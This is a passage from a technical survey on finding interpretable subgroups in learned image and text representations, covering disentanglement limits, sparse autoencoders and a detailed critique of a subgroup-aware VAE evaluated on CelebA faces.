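The researchers also found no way to recognise the good runs without labels, since reconstruction error and other unsupervised measures showed no clear relation to disentanglement. In another test, they chose the best setting on one dataset, where the factors were known, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed on the same dataset and the same score, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different too. An analyst with real photographs is in the position of the last two tests, because the factors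 are unknown and the columns can't be scored against them.

The penalties generally made the latent variables uncorrelated when the researchers sampled values using each variable's mean and spread. But analysts normally use only the means, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty increased. A search over correlated means tends to produce near-duplicate selectors.

An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another. The experiments covered small networks and mostly artificial images, so the percentages may not hold for today's large pretrained models, but the theorem still applies because it concerns the data and not the size of the network.

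### What can break the tie

Labels are the most direct remedy. If a few faces are labeled for hair length, the analyst can check which column matches the labels, and $z_1$ matches them better than $u_1$. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, recommend studying methods that use a limited number of labels or weaker information. For example, knowing that two photographs share a factor can help even if nobody has recorded its value. Like hand-built features, labels can only cover properties people have thought of.

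Arab and colleagues cite the theorem and use the target variable as indirect supervision, which requires no extra data because subgroup discovery always has a target variable. This makes the columns more relevant but may not separate the concepts. If the target has a correlation of 0.3 with both hair length and lightness of skin, its correlation with $u_1$ is √2 × 0.3, or about 0.42. A training method that rewards correlation with the target would therefore prefer the mixture. In their experiment, hair length and skin colour appeared in separate latent variables, but they judged this by looking at generated faces and called the evidence anecdotal.

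If a network mixes concepts only linearly, statistical independence can be enough to identify them. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) show in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* that the classical methods of principal component analysis and independent component analysis can recover independent concepts that do not follow a Gaussian distribution. A linear mixture of uniform factors, for instance, leaves a visible trace, like the rotated square. The percentile trick would hide that trace, but it is nonlinear and so is ruled out here. They also developed methods for concepts that depend on each other. Across hundreds of trained models, their methods matched the known factors up to 29% better than competing methods, though they describe the conditions for a guarantee as strict.

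Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that each input contains only a few of the possible concepts. Suppose most photographs contain neither a dog nor a bicycle, and those with a dog rarely contain a bicycle. If dogs and bicycles each have their own column, a photograph of just a dog has one nonzero entry. Rotating the two columns by 45 degrees gives it two nonzero entries, so a method that penalizes nonzero entries will choose the original columns.

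Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this preference into a uniqueness theorem. They assume that a dictionary of M directions can reproduce every representation exactly, using at most K directions at a time. They also assume that the directions are sufficiently distinct and that the data contain every combination of K features in enough different strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can reproduce the representations with fewer than K directions at a time, and a dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them for some input.

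They illustrate the idea with the invented word "sidewalktree". It saves space for someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk, but describing a tree alone would take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". If trees and sidewalks always occurred together, there would be no basis for treating them as separate concepts. The theorem's assumptions are also demanding, and the authors acknowledge that such a strong conclusion might count as evidence against the hypothesis that representations have this form. Even a unique dictionary could contain directions that people have no words for.

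Data from varied environments can also help identify the factors. Suppose a second collection of photographs has the same kinds of faces but a hair-length variance of 4 instead of 1, while skin tone varies as before. In this collection, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are still independent, but the covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. This rules out the rotated explanation, because its factors are not independent in both collections. The reasoning requires the factors to be independent within each collection and to affect the photographs in the same way in both.

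Liu and colleagues use a related diversity condition in their theorem about language models. If the representation has m numbers, the model needs at least m + 1 possible next tokens (words or parts of words) whose output weights differ in all m dimensions. They consider this a mild assumption. Together with two other conditions, it yields the approximate linear mixture of log-probabilities described in the previous section. They still need sparsity to unmix it.

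### The shape of a concept in a representation

The remedies so far treat a concept as one column or one direction. Researchers have proposed other forms, and each needs a different selector.

| Shape | What represents the concept | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | one fixed combination of the numbers | the weighted sum is above a cut-off |
| Region | a cloud of nearby points | the distance from the centre is below a cut-off |
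| Subspace | several directions together, such as a plane | the part of the representation in that subspace is longer than a cut-off |
| Curved manifold | positions along a curve or surface | the representation is close to the curve, and its nearest point lies in a chosen interval |

A direction is the simplest choice and suits a property that becomes stronger or weaker. The success of linear probes supports this choice for many concepts. A region, or cloud of points, suits a category whose members resemble one another without lying along a line. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) treats a word's representations as such a cloud and studies the similarities between them without assuming a particular shape. The distance test in the table is one way to define a region, but a long or irregular cloud would need a more flexible boundary.

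When a concept is represented by a subspace, as in the blocks of dictionary entries that Fel and colleagues proposed, the length of the block's vector measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety is present. In one block, for example, positions ranged from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. "The block's vector is longer than 2" is a reasonable selector for the whole concept. But a cut-off on a single coordinate is arbitrary, because rotating the block's axes leaves the reconstruction unchanged, which is a smaller version of the earlier rotation problem. Fel and colleagues choose axes by how much the data vary along them. This gives repeatable axes but does not ensure that each one has a meaning.

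They also measured how many dimensions visual concepts need. When they allowed each block up to 16 dimensions in the image model DINOv3, the blocks used about three on average. The best single block identified the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, more accurately than the best single entry of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

Days of the week show why a curve needs different treatment. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Saturday and Sunday on the right, on either side of the horizontal axis. Saturday and Sunday both have a horizontal coordinate of 0.90, and Friday and Monday both have 0.22. A cut-off at 0.5 selects the weekend, but no cut-off on this coordinate can separate Monday from Friday. Separating them requires the vertical coordinate or, more simply, a selector defined by position around the circle.

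Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such a cycle in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences from templates, varying only the day, year, temperature or colour, and plotted the representations from one layer. The days formed a loop, and the colours formed a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. Gradually moving a representation from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to that of the "Thursday" points smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers, so the model was using this structure.

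Two other papers support this. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits curves for days, months, ages and letters, and a two-dimensional surface for an artificial grid that the model learned from its prompt. Moving along each coordinate of that surface controlled a separate dimension of the grid. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes that purely linear concept representations are often inadequate, but adds that suitable continuous scales are harder to find in ordinary language.

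*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises a theorem by Modell and colleagues that predicts the shape of a concept's representations when its values have natural distances between them. If the correspondence between values and representations is continuous and one-to-one, the representations form a manifold with the same topology as the concept. Age should therefore produce a curve with two ends, and the day of the week a closed loop.

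Most of this evidence concerns concepts that researchers chose because they have an obvious order or cycle. It does not show that "expresses shock" lies on a curve. In a footnote, Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope. They treat a direction as the special case where the manifold is a straight ray.

Choosing a method involves guessing what shape concepts take. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), some sparse autoencoders work best when a flat boundary can separate the concepts, and others when the concepts differ in angle. A method can miss concepts that don't fit its assumption. Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders usually split a curve among many dictionary features. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. A search that can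 only join such features with "and" would struggle to express "after 1990", although it is a simple interval on the curve.

### General and specific concepts

The sixth requirement needs more detail, because a method may find "tennis" and "tennis racket" without relating them properly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven requirements for such hierarchies, in which the general concept is the parent and the specific one is the child.

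| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand each concept in the hierarchy. |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis". |
| Sibling similarity | All the children of "tennis" have tennis in common. |
| Activation implication | "Tennis" is active whenever "tennis racket" is. |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, "tennis" is usually at least as strong. |
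| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, at least one of its children often is too. |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" tends to be stronger when its active children are stronger. |

The first three concern meaning and the other four concern behaviour on individual items. Activation implication, for example, is the conditional probability

$$P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active})$$

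which should be close to 1. Activation dominance need only hold on average. Grandien and colleagues give the example of an egg, which may be easy to recognise even when it is unclear whether it came from a chicken.

Sibling similarity also depends on the network that produced the representations. In one hierarchy built from the representations of CLIP, a model trained on images together with text, swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables all came under "pool". Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the shared word. People can recognise each child concept, but the parent reflects the several meanings of an English word rather than a visual property.

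When a specific concept is active, the more general concept it implies should be active too. This requirement conflicts with the sparsity that helps make a dictionary unique. To represent a photograph of a tennis racket properly, a sparse autoencoder should activate both "tennis" and "tennis racket". But it can use one fewer active entry by including the information about tennis in the "tennis racket" entry and leaving "tennis" inactive. Researchers call this absorption.

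Absorption can hide a subgroup. Suppose a classifier has an overall error rate of 10%, and the data include 100 photographs of tennis, 60 with a racket and 40 without. The classifier misclassifies 18 of the 60 and 2 of the 40, so its error rate on tennis is 20%, twice the average. If "tennis racket" has absorbed "tennis", the selector "tennis is active" covers only the 40 photographs without a racket. The error rate on those is 5%, so the classifier appears to do unusually well on tennis.

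Grandien and colleagues also describe a softer form, in which both entries are active but a stronger child weakens the parent. A selector with a cut-off on the parent would then miss the clearest photographs of rackets. They found that absorption, in one form or the other, was a persistent problem in the sparse autoencoders they tested, and suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent parents and children might be more useful.

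A larger dictionary may ease this conflict. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg extend their theory to hierarchies and predict that a large enough dictionary, trained with suitable sparsity, will contain both parents and children. An analyst who already knows the hierarchy can define the general selector as "tennis or any of its children is active" before the search begins. This recovers the photographs missed when the parent is inactive, and it lets a search that joins selectors only with "and" treat tennis as a single property.

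## Training a representation so that subgroups can be read from it

An ordinary autoencoder learns its columns before anyone searches for subgroups, so nothing in its training favours columns that make good selectors. Arab and colleagues, who were probably the first to define selectors over latent variables learned from images, let the search influence the training. Their subgroup-aware variational autoencoder (VAE) adds one term, based on the target variable, to the ordinary VAE loss.

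### The loss of an ordinary VAE

During training, a VAE draws each latent variable's value at random from a bell curve with the mean μ and spread σ that the encoder computed, and the decoder builds its copy of the photograph from the drawn values. The loss for a photograph $x$ with copy $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,\hat{x}) + \sum_{j} KL\big(q_j(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up, over all latent variables, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent variable's bell curve $q_j$ and the standard Gaussian, called the prior. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, write this divergence out. For one latent variable it is

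$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

A latent variable with mean 0 and spread 1 for every photograph adds no penalty, but it gives the decoder no information. A mean of 1 with a spread of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.82, so the information is worth keeping only if it reduces the reconstruction error by at least that much. The penalty therefore discourages unnecessary latent variables. It also tends to keep the distribution of each variable's values roughly bell-shaped across the whole collection.

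*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, warns that a prior with one peak, such as a single bell curve, may blur the distinctions between subpopulations. One remedy is a prior with several peaks.

### A stand-in for subgroup quality

Ideally, the loss would include the quality function, but backpropagation cannot use it. Suppose a selector covers all faces whose value for latent 40 is below −1. Moving one face from −0.90 to −0.95 leaves it outside the subgroup, so the coverage, target share and quality all stay the same. Moving it past −1 makes them jump. The derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

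Arab and colleagues replace quality with correlation, which changes smoothly with every value. Training repeats these steps for each batch of photographs:

1. The encoder computes the latent variables, and the decoder reconstructs the photographs.
2. The method cuts each latent variable into low, middle and high values, and beam search finds the best k subgroups in the batch.
3. For each latent variable in those subgroups, the method computes the correlation r with the target variable and takes 1 − r².
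4. It averages these numbers, multiplies the average by a weight λ and adds the result to the loss.
5. Backpropagation updates the weights. The reconstruction error affects both networks, but the new term affects only the encoder.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,\hat{x}) + \sum_{j \in L} KL\big(q_j(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|L_{SD}|}\sum_{j \in L_{SD}} \left(1 - r_j^2\right)$$

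where $L$ contains all the latent variables and $L_{SD}$ only those in the current best subgroups. For example, if the best subgroup uses two latent variables with correlations of −0.3 and 0.2, the average is (0.91 + 0.96)/2 = 0.935. Strengthening the first correlation to −0.5 lowers the average to 0.855. Arab and colleagues restrict the term to the best subgroups because applying it to every latent variable would lead to poor reconstructions. (Their printed training algorithm omits the Kullback–Leibler term that their equation includes, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the published code.)

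Correlation is a reasonable stand-in if the target becomes steadily more common along a latent variable. Suppose half of all faces have the target property, and its probability rises linearly with a normally distributed latent variable. Among faces more than one standard deviation above the mean, the share with the property is then about 0.5 + 0.76r, where r is the correlation. If r is 0.3, that share is about 73%.

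Correlation is a poor stand-in for dependence if the relationship changes direction. *Through a fair looking-glass* (Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2022) pairs the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with their squares. The correlation is zero even though the first number determines the second. If a disease were common at both extremes of a latent variable and rare in between, either extreme would select a subgroup with the disease very well, but the added term would have its worst possible value, 1.

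Rewarding each latent variable separately also encourages redundancy. Two latent variables that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the target must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other, so joining them with "and" may add little. Also, if a latent variable enters the best subgroup by chance early in training, further training strengthens its correlation with the target, which makes the search more likely to choose it again.

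### Low, middle and high

With cut-offs one standard deviation either side of the mean, about 16% of the values on a bell curve are low, 68% middle and 16% high. Every subgroup in the published list combines two conditions, each "low" or "high". If the two latent variables are independent, such a pair covers about 2.5% of the faces (0.159 × 0.159), whatever the variables represent. The reported coverages of 2 to 4% therefore follow largely from the cut-offs and do not show how large the groups naturally are.

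The cut-offs also limit the quality. About 51% of the faces carry the label "attractive", so at α = 0.5 a pair of conditions that covers 2.5% of all faces can score at most 0.077, even if every face it covers has the label. A single "low" or "high" condition could score up to 0.194.

The cut-offs depend on each latent variable's standard deviation, so even a variable that hardly varies gets a low and a high group. Müller and colleagues avoided this by comparing each latent variable's variance with the prior's and using fewer latent variables if some hardly varied.

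### Results on celebrity faces

Arab and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and used two of the labels, "attractive" and "male", as targets. They compared three VAEs: a plain one, one trained normally and then fine-tuned with the added term, and one trained with the term from the start. The settings were α = 0.5, a beam width of 10, k = 1 and λ = 10.

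| Target | Model | Target share | Coverage | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Plain VAE | 0.771 | 0.023 | 7593.6 |
| Attractive | Fine-tuned | 0.833 | 0.028 | 7613.4 |
| Attractive | Added term from the start | 0.953 | 0.027 | 7708.7 |
| Male | Plain VAE | 0.784 | 0.025 | 7591.8 |
| Male | Fine-tuned | 0.990 | 0.038 | 7614.8 |
| Male | Added term from the start | 0.993 | 0.037 | 7619.3 |

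The target shares and coverages appear to be averages over the ten subgroups that each search returned, because the fine-tuned "attractive" row matches the averages of its published list. The added term raised the target share for both targets and increased the reconstruction error by at most 1.5%, although one person's smile disappeared from the copy. Arab and colleagues consider fine-tuning the best compromise.

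They also trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict each target from the latent variables. Precision is the fraction of its positive predictions that were correct, recall is the fraction of true cases it found, and F1 combines the two.

| Target | Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Plain VAE | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
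| Attractive | Fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Attractive | Added term from the start | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Male | Plain VAE | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Male | Fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Male | Added term from the start | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The improvement for "male" is large, but the starting point is suspiciously low. With the plain VAE, the classifier found only 7% of the men. Müller and colleagues also trained a VAE on CelebA, without giving it any labels, and one of its 32 latent variables clearly represented gender. Their encoder was stronger, since it started from a network trained on another image collection, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a weak baseline would exaggerate the benefit of the added term. (The figures in the table also imply that about 42% of the photographs show men, not the 49% that Arab and colleagues state.)

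For "attractive", fine-tuning left the accuracy at 0.66. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, predicted the same label from the other 39 labels with an accuracy of 0.79. So even the best of the three representations, at 0.70, seems to capture less of what the annotators responded to than a human-written list of attributes does.

The third set of results lists the subgroups from the fine-tuned "attractive" model. The last column gives the quality at α = 0.5, calculated from the published counts.

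| Subgroup | Description | Faces | Coverage | Target share | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 low, 78 high | 5,428 | 0.027 | 0.859 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 40 low, 79 low | 5,060 | 0.025 | 0.846 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 14 low, 40 low | 7,260 | 0.036 | 0.836 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 40 low, 75 high | 4,692 | 0.023 | 0.834 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 40 low, 89 high | 5,362 | 0.026 | 0.831 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 40 low, 69 low | 6,568 | 0.032 | 0.827 | 0.057 |
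| 7 | 40 low, 99 low | 5,276 | 0.026 | 0.827 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 40 low, 80 low | 5,344 | 0.026 | 0.826 | 0.051 |
| 9 | 19 high, 40 low | 5,438 | 0.027 | 0.824 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 40 low, 54 low | 5,327 | 0.026 | 0.815 | 0.049 |

Arab and colleagues interpret subgroup 1 as people with long hair and lighter skin, and subgroup 2 as people with long hair and a narrower jaw. They call subgroup 1 the top subgroup, but the table is sorted by target share, not quality. By their own quality function, subgroup 3 should come first, because it scores √0.0358 × (0.836 − 0.513) = 0.061, while subgroup 1 scores √0.0268 × (0.859 − 0.513) = 0.057. Perhaps they only sorted the table this way after the search.

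All ten subgroups include the condition "latent 40 is low", so they are all refinements of one selector. Their sizes add up to 55,755. If the values of latent 40 follow a bell curve, only about 32,000 faces have a low value, so many faces must belong to more than one subgroup.

The list does not include latent 40 by itself. A single condition covers about 16% of the faces, so "latent 40 is low" would outscore every pair if at least 67% of those faces were labeled "attractive". That seems likely, because otherwise each of the ten second conditions would have to raise the share of faces with that label by about 15 percentage points or more. So the simplest description, "long hair", may have been the best one.

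### A copied label or a concept

The added term rewards the encoder for putting the target into a latent variable. A network trained this way on "male" can learn a variable that means "looks male", and the search will then find that people who look male usually have the label "male". This could produce a target share of 99% without identifying any property, such as a beard or a short haircut, that distinguishes the two groups.

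The prior does not prevent such copying. Suppose a bell-shaped latent variable is positive for every man and negative for every woman, with equal numbers of men and women. Its squared correlation with the label is 0.64. It still has the shape that the prior favours, and everyone in its high group is a man. High target shares alone are therefore not enough to show that the method has discovered a concept.

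The evaluation also used the training photographs. Arab and colleagues applied the search to all 202,599 images and mention no separate set for testing the subgroups. The encoder learned from the same labels that later determined the target shares, so it could have memorised some of them. The random forest results come from five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data after training on the other four. But if the encoder had already learned from the labels in every fold, cross-validation did not test the encoder on unseen data. Sampling error is a minor issue because each subgroup has more than 4,000 faces.

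Separating the data properly is especially important with CelebA. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) note in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that the photographs show only 10,177 people, with about 20 photographs of each, and that CelebA's recommended split keeps each person in one part. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces. A random split could put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) clusters images from a validation set and then assigns separate test images to the clusters.

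Memorisation might help explain the 95.3% target share for "attractive". The two copies of a duplicate face had contradictory labels in 482 of 5,068 pairs, or 9.5%. If such errors are random, about 5% of the labels are unreliable even as a record of the original annotations. A target share of 95.3% is close to the maximum that this error rate would allow for typical faces. The annotators may have been more consistent about the extreme faces in a subgroup, so only a test on new people could show whether memorisation contributed.

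The target label, "attractive", also reflects its annotators' taste. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, two new annotators disagreed about "attractive" on 377 of 1,000 photographs, but about "male" on only 23. According to a description repeated in *Fairness GAN* (2018), the original annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. Arab and colleagues suggest that the subgroups could reveal the annotators' biases, which is a more defensible use than drawing conclusions about attractiveness.

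"Latent 40 is low" may also be partly a substitute for "not male", if long-haired people in CelebA are mostly women. Rajabi and colleagues report that in their training set, 67.9% of the photographs without the label "male" were labelled attractive, compared with 27.9% of those with it. The selector "not male" therefore covers about 58% of CelebA and scores about 0.13 at α = 0.5, twice the score of the best published subgroup.

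But sex cannot explain the whole result. Even if everyone in subgroup 1 were a woman, the expected target share would be about 68%, below the reported 86%. Park and He also provide some independent support for the skin-colour condition. They grouped CelebA's labels and compared the faces that best fitted each group. Among both women and men, faces in the "Pale Skin" group were more likely to be labelled attractive than faces in a group defined largely by youth, makeup and smiling. They caution that "Pale Skin" is not a validated measure of skin tone, and according to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), 76% of the photographs with this label show women.

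### Names read off by eye

Arab and colleagues named the latent variables by changing one at a time, decoding the result and looking at how the face changed, a method called latent traversal. They recommend a user study for future work but did not do one, so other people might have chosen different names, especially for a latent variable that changes two features at once.

They could also have compared the latent variables with CelebA's other labels. If latent 78 represents skin colour, its values should differ between faces with and without the label "Pale Skin". This check would be imperfect, because Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about that label on 237 of 1,000 photographs. No such check was possible for hair length, because none of the 40 labels describes it. That counts in favour of the method, since it suggests the search can find properties that nobody labelled.

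Because a traversal shows images generated by the decoder, while a selector applies to real photographs, Müller and colleagues also looked at the real photographs with the lowest and highest values of a latent variable. In a collection of lemon photographs, the traversal of one variable appeared to show that it controlled the zoom. The real photographs confirmed this, with close-ups mostly at one extreme and more distant shots at the other.

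Inspecting every latent variable takes time, and the published subgroups refer to variables numbered as high as 99. *Exploring Latent Pathways* (2024), a study of autonomous driving, describes traversal as hard to scale and automates part of it. Its tool decodes each image twice, once with a latent variable raised and once with it lowered, and reports which object classes contain most of the changed pixels. This could work for a latent variable that adds or removes a car, but not for one that tracks a property without a single location, such as age.

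### Compressing a table without the target

Van der Haar, Nagelkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Subgroup Discovery Through Auto-Encoding*, also searched over learned columns, but they started with ordinary tables and wanted to save time. They trained a plain autoencoder to compress each table without information about the target, then ran existing search algorithms on the compressed columns.

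They tested six datasets and scored subgroups by weighted relative accuracy, the quality function with α = 1. Their results for beam search with at most two selectors include a clear success and a clear failure. The Indoor dataset has 21,048 rows, and its target was whether a row belonged to building 2. The Mushroom dataset has 8,124 rows, and its target was whether a mushroom was poisonous.

| | Indoor, original | Indoor, compressed | Mushroom, original | Mushroom, compressed |
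|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | 522 | 9 | 22 | 5 |
| Search time (seconds) | 47,644 | 187 | 309 | 46 |
| Encoding time (seconds) | – | 650 | – | 133 |
| Tuning time (seconds) | – | 4,980 | – | 1,184 |
| Best quality | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.163 |
| Mean quality of the top 100 | 0.114 | 0.149 | 0.226 | 0.153 |
| Fraction of rows in at least one subgroup | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.566 | 0.553 |

On Indoor, the search took about three minutes instead of more than 13 hours. With tuning and encoding included, the total was 97 minutes, still about eight times faster, and the subgroups were better. Van der Haar and colleagues suggest that single uncompressed columns carried too little information to form good subgroups with only two selectors, whereas each compressed column could combine information from many columns.

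The Mushroom dataset left little room for improvement, because weighted relative accuracy cannot exceed 0.25 for any yes-or-no target and the original columns already reached 0.242. Compression reduced this score by a third, and the whole process, including tuning and encoding, took more than four times as long as the original search.

The benefit on Indoor also depended on the search algorithm. Best-first search, which extends the most promising descriptions first, took 109 seconds on the original columns, far less than tuning and encoding took. Compression raised its best quality only from 0.107 to 0.109 and lowered the mean quality of its top 100 from 0.106 to 0.032.

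Because the autoencoder never uses the target, it cannot copy the label, and the same compressed table can be used for several targets. But van der Haar and colleagues acknowledge that the rules become hard or impossible to interpret. They suggest looking at the original columns for the rows in a subgroup. In a census dataset with high income as the target, this showed that the best subgroup contained only people with higher levels of education. This works because the original table has named columns, which a collection of photographs lacks.

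### Using the target later, or more directly

Neither method seems to have a direct successor. The closest later work on images is by Müller and colleagues, who wanted to find shortcuts in datasets. They train a VAE without the labels, then use the labels to rank its latent variables. They rank them in two ways, by how far apart the classes lie along each variable and by the weights of a simple classifier. A person then looks at traversals of the highest-ranked variables and decides whether each variable is a legitimate feature or a shortcut.

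They tried this on five image collections and one of audio recordings. In each, a shortcut was among the top three latent variables on both rankings. On CelebA, the target was blond or dark hair, and the third-ranked latent variable represented gender. In chest X-rays, a latent variable for the patient's position separated COVID-19 cases from the others, because the two sets of images came from different sources. In the lemon collection, close-ups were mostly of bad lemons, a shortcut that they believe nobody had noticed before.

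Training the encoder without the target prevents it from copying the label, but the impossibility theorem in the previous section implies that this doesn't guarantee separate concepts. Müller and colleagues found that the latent variable for the patient's position could also change the appearance of the lungs. They ranked individual latent variables and did not search for conjunctions, though beam search could do so on the same columns. An unsupervised VAE may also miss a property that is important for the target but affects few pixels, because encoding it hardly reduces the reconstruction error. The term Arab and colleagues added can help with such properties.

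Newer search methods offer a replacement for the correlation term. Xu and Vreeken use soft rules, as does *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026). In a soft rule, a condition has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. With a soft version of "latent 40 is below −1", moving a face's value from −0.90 to −0.95 might raise its membership in the subgroup from 0.450 to 0.475. The subgroup's size and target share then change slightly, so the quality has a usable gradient.

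Both methods learn rules over columns that already have names. In principle, the gradient could also be passed back into an image encoder, with a smooth version of subgroup quality as the training objective. This objective would work when the target is common at both extremes of a latent variable, where correlation fails, but it would still reward the encoder for copying the label.

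## Extracting candidate concepts from a pretrained model

Analysts do not need to train a new encoder for every target variable, because large pretrained models already represent many concepts. The task is to separate those concepts, usually with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) introduced earlier. Each entry in the SAE's dictionary, called a dictionary feature, has a strength for every item, and these strengths form one column of the new table. SAE training does not use the target variable, so it cannot copy the label into a column.

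### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoders described so far compress an item into fewer numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have more features than the representation has numbers, but it allows only a few of them to be active for any one item. This matches the earlier assumption that each item contains few concepts.

The version that Movva and colleagues trained on texts processes a representation $e$ in four steps:

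1. The encoder subtracts a learned vector $b$, which acts as a centre for the data, and computes a score for each of the $M$ dictionary features.
2. It keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all the others to zero, along with any negative ones among the $k$. The remaining numbers are the strengths $z$.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction, adds up the results and adds $b$ back. This gives the reconstruction $\hat{e}$.
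4. During training, backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between $e$ and $\hat{e}$.

In symbols, with $c$ for a learned constant per feature and the feature directions as the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$,

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b) + c)\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2$$

Suppose a headline has the representation (2, 1, 0.1), the dictionary has five features, k is 2, and b and c are zero. For simplicity, let each feature's score be the dot product of its direction with the representation, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

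| Dictionary feature | Direction | Score | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surprise | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| question to the reader | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| animals | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 | 0 | none |
| video | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.52 | 0 | none |
| politics | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −1.28 | 0 | none |

The two contributions add up to (2, 1, 0), so the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. If k were 1, only "surprise" would remain, and the error would rise to 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The names in the first column only make the example readable, since a real SAE's features are numbered. These features often correspond to concepts anyway, because separate directions for common concepts keep the number of active entries low, as in the earlier example of dogs and bicycles.

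A feature that never reaches the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so ordinary training does not change it. Movva and colleagues treat a feature as dead once it has not reached the top k for 256 consecutive training steps. They add a second loss term, weighted at 1/32, that trains up to 2k dead features to reproduce the error left by the active ones.

Other SAEs drop the limit k and instead penalise the sum of the strengths, which lets the number of active features vary between items. The Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, must reconstruct each item several times, using only the first m features for various values of m (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*). The early features therefore have to work without the later ones, which encourages them to be general. *Glyph* (2026) applies Matryoshka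 SAEs with a top-k limit to representations of medical images, reports and laboratory results, and joins the features from all three sources into one table. In principle, a single rule over that table could combine a finding on a scan with an abnormal blood test.

### What dictionary size and k change

Movva and colleagues use restaurant reviews to illustrate the effect of M and k. With M = 16 and k = 4, an SAE might learn one feature for any mention of price. With M = 32, it might learn separate features for high and low prices, and with k also raised to 8, it might learn a feature for something as minor as the number of exclamation marks. Very large dictionaries can produce redundant or uninterpretable features, and they may lose the general concept. For example, an SAE with 1,024 features might represent cheap cocktails during happy hour but have no feature for price. On headlines, training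 a small and a large SAE and combining their features helped.

They chose the combination of M and k whose features best predicted the target on validation data, using a fixed number of features. So the target influences the size of the dictionary, though not its training.

This choice also affects coverage. At most k of the M features are active for each text, so on average a feature is active for at most k/M of the texts.

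| Dataset | M | k | Average coverage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki, 5 topics | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Wiki, 15 topics, and Bills | 64 | 4 | 6.3% |
| Headlines, small SAE | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Headlines, large SAE | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Yelp | 1,024 | 32 | 3.1% |
| Congress | 4,096 | 32 | 0.8% |

Individual features can be much more common or much rarer than average. But if two typical Congress features occurred independently, only about 7 of the 114,000 training excerpts would have both, so a dictionary this fine-grained suits single selectors better than conjunctions.

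### Clusters, topics and dictionary features

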